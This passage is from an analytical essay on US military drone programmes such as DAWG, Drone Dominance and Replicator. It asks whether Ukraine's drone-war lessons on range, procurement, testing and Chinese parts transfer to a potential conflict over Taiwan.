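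DAWG's future depends on Congress. It received $226 million for fiscal 2026, and the Trump administration asked for $54.6 billion for fiscal 2027. All but $1 billion was to come through reconciliation, a special budget procedure. That route looked increasingly unlikely to succeed when Breaking Defense's *‘Truly concerns me’* (2026) covered the request in September. Lieutenant General Steven Marks, DAWG's director, warned that momentum would fade without the money and cited "what they're doing in Ukraine" as one reason for his concern. He would not describe any of DAWG's systems because they are all secret. In October, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth was still asking for $50 billion through reconciliation to expand drone production (Oliverio, *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says*, 2026).

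### Later programmes

The Pentagon has since started the Drone Dominance Program, which looks much more like Ukraine's drone war. The programme buys cheap one-way attack drones, including FPVs, after competitions called "Gauntlets" in which soldiers fly and score the competing drones. Hegseth prepared for it in a July 2025 memorandum, in which he cited Ukraine, where drones were causing most of that year's casualties, and told the services to treat small drones as consumable supplies.

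The original plan was to buy about 340,000 drones for $1 billion over two years, at $5,000 each in the first phase and $2,300 in the last, according to the U.S. Army's *War Department asks industry to make more than 300K drones, quickly, cheaply*. The Pentagon has since lowered its goal to more than 200,000 drones by January 2028 (West 2026, the Senate testimony of DIU's director, Owen West). The target price for the final phase has risen to about $3,000, according to Eurasia Review's *U.S. Drone Dominance Program Receives First Order, Gauntlet II Gets Underway*. If the full $1 billion bought only 200,000 drones, each would cost $5,000, which is five times Allen's figure for a Ukrainian FPV but between a fortieth and a hundredth of the Replicator average.

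The Pentagon ordered about 30,000 drones after the first Gauntlet and plans to buy about 60,000 more from the winners of the second, according to *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program* (Harper, 2026). The drones are improving quickly. Only 24% of those in the first contest flew 10 kilometres, while in the second all 11 models that the organisers tested at long distance reached 15. But a lack of parts was holding up the first deliveries, according to *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners* (Roblin, 2026). At its 2026 target rate, Ukraine would produce the whole 200,000 in about ten days.

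The programme also borrows a way of working. West told the Senate that winning firms would deal directly with front-line test units and revise their drones every few weeks or months. Hegseth said in September 2026 that Ukraine's lesson was "not that one type of drone wins wars" but the need for a system built to adapt (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). He was announcing a military command that would both buy and use drones, which he hopes to establish by October 2027. Ukraine's influence is much easier to document here than in Replicator's purchases, because Hegseth cited the country as his example and the Pentagon is buying the kind of drone Ukraine is known for.

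Replicator 2 also responds to the spread of small drones, but by defending against them. In August 2025 Hegseth moved its resources into a new counter-drone organisation, Joint Interagency Task Force 401, which announced its first purchase under the programme in January 2026. The Congressional Research Service's briefing links that purchase to the DroneHunter F700, an interceptor drone made by Fortem Technologies.

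The word "blueprint" comes closest to the literal truth for an American drone modeled on an Iranian one. Kumar told the Brookings audience about a recently declassified project to reverse-engineer the Shahed, a long-range attack drone that Iran designed and Russia has launched at Ukrainian cities in large numbers. If the Pentagon learned the value of this weapon from the war in Ukraine, it learned from Russia's use of it. The project was almost certainly LUCAS, the Low-cost Uncrewed Combat Attack System. Work on it began before Kumar left the Pentagon in early 2025, and she expected such drones to cost between $10,000 and $50,000.

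## Whether Ukraine's lessons transfer to the United States

A drone that works in Ukraine may be useless to American forces in the Pacific, where they would fight far from their bases and mostly at sea and in the air. Ukraine's methods for buying and improving drones depend less on geography, but it developed them during an invasion and relies heavily on Chinese parts that American law bars from Pentagon drones.

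### Distance

An ordinary FPV drone flies only a few kilometres, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine dominates the drone war at the front*. Drones that trail a fibre-optic cable fly much further. Mykhailo Fedorov, then first deputy prime minister, said in Ukrinform's *Ukrainian fiber-optic drones reach strike range of over 40 kilometers* that developers had taken three months to double their range from 20 kilometres. The Ptashka holds the record with a range of 50 kilometres, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s Ptashka smashes strike quadcopter records*.

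The Taiwan Strait is 130 kilometres wide at its narrowest, according to ABS-CBN's *The Taiwan Strait* (2024), so even a Ptashka would get less than two-fifths of the way across. Defense Priorities, a Washington think tank, puts Taiwan more than 1,700 miles (2,700 kilometres) from Guam, over fifty times the Ptashka's range, and more than 5,000 miles from Hawaii. Drones with such short ranges would be far more useful to Taiwanese troops on the beach, because an invasion fleet has to come to them. A ship making 15 knots takes nearly two hours to cover the last 50 kilometres, but only about twenty minutes to cover the last ten.

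Justin Bronk, an air power specialist at RUSI, makes this geography central to his case against copying Ukraine. In the Foreign Affairs article *America's Drone Delusion*, Bronk (2025) put the maximum range of commonly used fibre-optic FPVs at about 15 miles (24 kilometres). The Ptashka can fly twice as far, but that does not weaken his argument. American fighters have a combat radius of only 350 to 600 miles, so their refuelling aircraft would have to fly dangerously close to Chinese missiles and fighters. Small drones cannot solve that problem, and they cannot shoot down ballistic missiles or fast, high-flying jets. Bronk accepts that Taiwan could use hundreds of thousands of small drones, or even millions, against a landing.

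Stacie Pettyjohn and her co-authors at the Center for a New American Security, another Washington think tank, largely agree with him about geography. For *Swarms over the Strait* (2024), they studied drone warfare in Libya, Nagorno-Karabakh and Ukraine, then ran a tabletop exercise on a war over Taiwan. They found that distance puts the United States at a serious disadvantage, and that drones with enough range and endurance will inevitably cost more than Ukraine's. They still want the Pentagon to buy more drones, including "good enough" long-range models that it can afford to lose and autonomous attack drones to overwhelm the air defences of Chinese ships. They would leave the FPVs to Taiwan's army, and suggest that Washington consider storing short- and medium-range American drones on the island before any war. That would solve the problem of distance, but they warn that the political risk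 might outweigh the military benefit.

Bronk and Pettyjohn differ mainly over whether a drone with enough range can be cheap enough to buy in bulk. Bronk expects even simple one-way models to cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. At that price, he argues, they do much the same job as the cruise missiles and decoys that America already makes too few of. Replicator's average price falls in his range, but Kumar expected the American copy of the Shahed to cost no more than $50,000. If that drone can get through Chinese defences for anywhere near $50,000, Bronk is too pessimistic, but he was thinking of drones capable enough to join a complex strike alongside crewed aircraft.

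He also fears that drones will take money from aircraft, ships and missiles. He expects each F-47, the Air Force's next fighter, to cost $300 million or more. Replicator's whole two-year budget would have bought about three at that price, so this was a weak objection to Replicator. It is a much stronger objection to the $54.6 billion request for DAWG, which would buy about 180.

### How much drones decide in Ukraine

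Other sceptics doubt that drones have been as decisive in Ukraine as their reputation suggests. In December 2023 Matthew Mai, who assumed that Ukraine had inspired Replicator, argued in The Diplomat's *Is the US Military Learning the Wrong Lessons About Drones?* that each side soon cancelled out the other's advantages. He cited Russian jamming, camouflage, tunnels, plastic decoy howitzers, night attacks and the metal screens that Russian crews welded over their tanks. He added that drones could slow the infantry they were meant to help, and that their radio signals could give away the operators' position. China was already equipping its army with anti-drone guns and jammers.

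Mai underestimated the drones. Over the next two years both armies worked around jamming with cables and automatic guidance, and drones came to cause most of the casualties. But the cables are a good example of his broader conclusion that adapting during a war matters more than the technology an army starts with.

Lieutenant Colonel William Murray, a U.S. Army engineer, argued in Small Wars Journal's *Beyond the Hype* (2025) that Ukraine was using drones as a substitute for artillery shells it did not have. He compared the drones' effect to a battalion's mortars. Rain and wind can ground drones, which carry small charges and need batteries, spare parts and trained crews. A battery of 155mm howitzers can suppress a wide area within minutes in any weather. Murray worried that American units were acquiring drones without a clear purpose while the Army neglected its guns.

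The shell shortage explains why Ukraine turned to drones, but not why they now cause so many of the casualties. Pettyjohn and her colleagues take a middle position, arguing that drones have worked best when they find targets for artillery, and Murray recommends using them in much the same way. Asia Times cited Murray's article as evidence that Replicator's premise was flawed, but he was writing about the Army's firepower and never mentioned Replicator. Artillery, his preferred weapon, would not help much in the opening phase of a Pacific war either, because neither a howitzer nor an FPV drone could reach Taiwan from Guam.

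Bronk argues that Ukraine lost key positions in 2024 and 2025 mainly because of Russian glide bombs, which weigh between 500 and 3,000 kilograms and can destroy deep shelters that small drones cannot. Russian jets release them from more than 40 miles behind the front, where Ukraine has no effective way to stop them. He writes that drones do most of the daily killing largely because neither side controls the air and both lost much of their armour early on. A war between China and the United States would begin with both countries' air forces and fleets intact.

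That is a good reason not to treat the Donbas as a rehearsal for Taiwan, but cheap drones could still be useful around Taiwan. In a 2024 article in the naval journal *Proceedings*, also summarised by Asia Times, Sam Tangredi argued that the Pentagon should buy anti-ship missiles, mines and torpedoes instead, and use small drones mainly as scouts. Pettyjohn and her colleagues cite a 2020 RAND study that found hundreds of cheap, networked drones could guide long-range missiles to an invasion fleet. That plan would require both drones and missiles, because the ships have to be found before missiles can hit them.

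### The hellscape plan

Admiral Samuel Paparo, the head of INDOPACOM, told the *Washington Post* in June 2024, "I want to turn the Taiwan Strait into an unmanned hellscape", as Taipei Times (2024) reported. Under his plan, American forces would flood the strait with thousands of uncrewed submarines, boats and aircraft as soon as such a fleet set out. This would give Taiwan, the United States and their partners time to assemble a full response.

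Paparo rejects the idea that copying Ukraine would be enough, even though the plan looks like Ukraine's drone war moved to sea. In November 2024 he described the Pacific as 8,000 miles across and said that a "pocket drone" with an hour's endurance would not do, according to Brookings' *Six takeaways from Commander of US Indo-Pacific Command Admiral Samuel Paparo*. He wanted larger systems too. Air Force planners had also been thinking about the Pacific for years before Replicator. Clint Hinote, then a lieutenant general, had led a team working on how to project air power there. In RAND's *Can Cheap Drones Be the Answer to Tensions in the Taiwan Strait?* (2023), published two months before Hicks's announcement, he said that the United States was not only losing its wargames against China but "losing the wargames faster".

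The most relevant Ukrainian precedent is in the Black Sea, where explosive boats and anti-ship missiles together prevented the Russian navy from controlling large areas. Pettyjohn and her colleagues recommend the same combination for Taiwan, plus underwater drones. The US Navy's drone boat programme has had more difficulty than Ukraine's. By August 2025, Asia Times, citing Reuters, had reported software failures, a collision and a capsized support vessel.

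Chinese reactions suggest that the idea has some force. In public, a defence ministry spokesman told advocates of the hellscape to prepare to "burn in hell". But *Crossing a Hellscape* (Easton, 2026), a study for the US Naval War College, found that many Chinese military experts took both the hellscape and Replicator seriously. They proposed laser weapons on ships, better electronic warfare and attacks on American supply lines, which are an obvious target if the drones have to cross an ocean to reach the strait. Easton thinks the Chinese authorities find the ideas worrying but probably do not believe the Americans have made them work.

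### How Ukraine buys drones

Distance matters much less to Bondar's main argument, which is about procurement. Her July 2025 study for CSIS, *Unleashing U.S. Military Drone Dominance*, draws on more than 50 interviews with Ukrainian soldiers, officials and manufacturers, and with Americans from military commands, purchasing offices and investment funds. Before the full-scale invasion, Ukraine took an average of 11 years to acquire a new weapon. At first the army could not buy FPV drones through official channels because its catalogue had no name for them, so volunteers raised the money. Acquisition now takes 18 months on average, and as little as six months for small expendable systems. The comparison may overstate the improvement, since the old average presumably included weapons much harder to develop than a quadcopter.

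Ukraine's government created a second procurement system alongside the old one instead of repairing it. In 2023 it set aside 30 billion hryvnias, roughly $800 million, for the state communications service to buy uncrewed systems from commercial firms under simpler rules. By 2025 such purchases came to about 165 billion hryvnias, nearly a third of Ukraine's spending on weapons and military equipment.

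Under the new system, soldiers describe a problem instead of writing a technical specification. Companies then develop a prototype, mostly with their own money because state grants are small. Experienced drone operators help test it under conditions close to combat, including real jamming, and have a decisive say in whether it passes. The defence ministry adds successful models to an approved list, and nearly 700 military units can buy from that list with their own budgets. In a pilot scheme, ten brigades order drones through an online marketplace, DOT-Chain Defence, where they can also leave reviews and request repairs.

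American combat units have budgets for pay and operations but not for buying weapons. Officers told Bondar that the formal requirements for a new system could run to hundreds of pages and take years to write. She urges three changes on the Pentagon:

- a separate budget for commercial technology, free of rigid requirements and usable for buying, testing and improving it;
- fewer of the security and classification rules that keep new firms out;
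- digital channels through which companies and the troops who use their products can work together in real time.

Replicator did not meet her first condition because it had to work within existing budgets. Asia Times reported that William Greenwalt of the American Enterprise Institute warned at the congressional hearing in October 2023 that the initiative would fail unless it operated outside the normal rules for buying and budgeting.

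Some American offices already work the way Bondar recommends. One Navy office told her researchers that it had cut the time it takes to agree on requirements from three years to three months. Bondar does not consider Ukraine "a one-to-one template". Ukrainian officials improvised as each obstacle arose, and several agencies now run digital tools that do not work well together.

### Learning without a war

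In *Closing the Loop*, an earlier CSIS article written while Replicator was still under way, Bondar called the initiative the most prominent of the Pentagon's efforts to acquire expendable drones. She concluded of those efforts as a whole that "simply buying drones is not enough". Ukrainian operators told her that either side often needed less than a week to find a way to fool the other's software. Placing tyres on top of a tank, for example, could confuse a drone's image recognition. Ukrainian soldiers also described quickly losing American drones, recently tested in the United States, over the forests near Kharkiv. The software could not identify objects in the dense greenery, and jamming of satellite navigation added to the problem.

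As a remedy, she proposes testing American drones in Ukraine. Promising models would go through short trials there, then spend one to three months with front-line units while a manufacturer's representative sent reports back to the engineers. The Pentagon could then consider the best models for programmes such as Replicator. A former DIU manager told her that drone companies in the United States could wait months for time on a test range.

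Bondar anticipated the objection that a war with China would need different drones. She answered that combat anywhere also teaches an army how inventive its enemy can be. Her argument is persuasive for software and jamming, where a weakness found near Kharkiv might otherwise go unnoticed until the United States was at war. It is less persuasive for navigation over open ocean or attacks on ships, and American companies would be studying Russia, not China.

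Ukraine has also created organisations to spread what its soldiers learn. In CSIS's *Why Ukraine is Establishing Unmanned Forces Across Its Defense Sector*, Bondar describes the Unmanned Systems Forces, a separate branch of the military established by law in September 2024. It keeps in touch with about 90% of the country's manufacturers of uncrewed systems and has written guidance on their use for every level from squad to battalion. Some of the best ideas still come from individual units. A battalion called the Da Vinci Wolves worked with two companies to mount a gun turret on a wheeled robot, which soldiers control with a Steam Deck games console. Bondar wants the US Army to put veterans of drone warfare in charge of similar work and to assign people to record what units discover.

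In *The Pentagon Needs its Own Drone Strategy, Not Ukraine's* (2026), the American Security Project, a Washington think tank, argued that the United States could learn more from Russia than from Ukraine. Russia's Rubicon unit, set up in 2024, fights, tests equipment, trains instructors and develops doctrine in a single organisation. The Russian military then standardises what works and mass-produces a limited number of models. Ukraine's freedom to experiment has left it with "dozens if not hundreds of different models", which complicates supply and makes each one more expensive to produce. The think tank considers Russia's approach a better fit for a country with a large, established arms industry.

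Rubicon is a serious example because its attacks on supply lines contributed to Ukraine's withdrawal from the Kursk region. But the contrast with Bondar is smaller than it looks, because she too wants a central list of approved drones that work with existing networks, and Ukraine's new branch writes common doctrine much as Rubicon does. The remaining dispute is whether front-line units or a central authority should choose the drones.

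Russia and Ukraine learn from losses every day, which an American force at peace cannot do. The American Security Project regards the Drone Dominance Program's competitions as a partial substitute, because soldiers test the drones in realistic missions. But it warns that the organisers could be preparing for another war like Ukraine's unless they keep revising the missions. Trials in Ukraine would not remove that danger and might increase it.

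### Parts from China

Neither approach to procurement will help much if American factories cannot get components. Defense One's *Can troops with 3D printers save the Pentagon’s mass-drone vision?* reported this objection from Michael MacKay, an adviser to Senator Joni Ernst, about two months after Replicator's launch. "We don't have an industrial base to do this", he said. If China stopped its exports, America would lack the carbon fibre, microelectronics, chips and motors to build even thousands of small drones. Ukraine could build so many because it bought cheap Chinese parts, while American laws and executive orders restricted such purchases, sometimes down to individual components.

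American industry has grown considerably since then. War on the Rocks' *At a Glance* (2026) counted 17 American companies making flight stacks, the computers and software that control a drone. It credits much of that growth to a 2020 Pentagon ban on drones with Chinese flight stacks, which suggests that restrictions can create suppliers as well as shortages. The Pentagon had also recently closed a loophole for motors. But the figures are approximate because companies report their own compliance with the rules. Experts also still disagree about how dependent the country is on China. When the *Wall Street Journal* published an analysis of China's advantages that spring, West, the DIU director, complained that it had left out dozens of American manufacturers.

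The first Drone Dominance orders offer a better test than a list of companies. The winners of the first Gauntlet had four and a half months to deliver. By late August 2026, more than five months after the event, they had delivered 13,440 of the 22,320 drones on the programme's public tracker. Only three of the eleven companies had finished, according to Roblin, and some of the delivered drones were still awaiting inspection. He blamed a shortage of permitted parts, including motors, chips, batteries and sensors. MacKay's claim that America could not build thousands of small drones is therefore out of date, but two of the bottlenecks he named remain.

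Washington is now spending heavily to secure a domestic supply of drone parts. In August the Pentagon conditionally backed an $820 million expansion of component production by PDW, the maker of Replicator's C-100 scout drone, according to TechRadar's *America pours $820 million into homegrown drone parts*. The same month, *US apply UAS tariffs amid fear of foreign dependency* (Hill, 2026) reported tariffs of up to 100% on foreign drones and components. These measures may eventually give American companies a secure supply of parts, but the tariffs will probably make drones more expensive in the meantime.

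They also complicate Bondar's advice. She wants the Pentagon to relax checks on where components come from during early trials, so that small companies can get designs to soldiers quickly. A company could then show that its drone works with Chinese motors, but to replace them before production it would need a permitted supplier with motors to sell.
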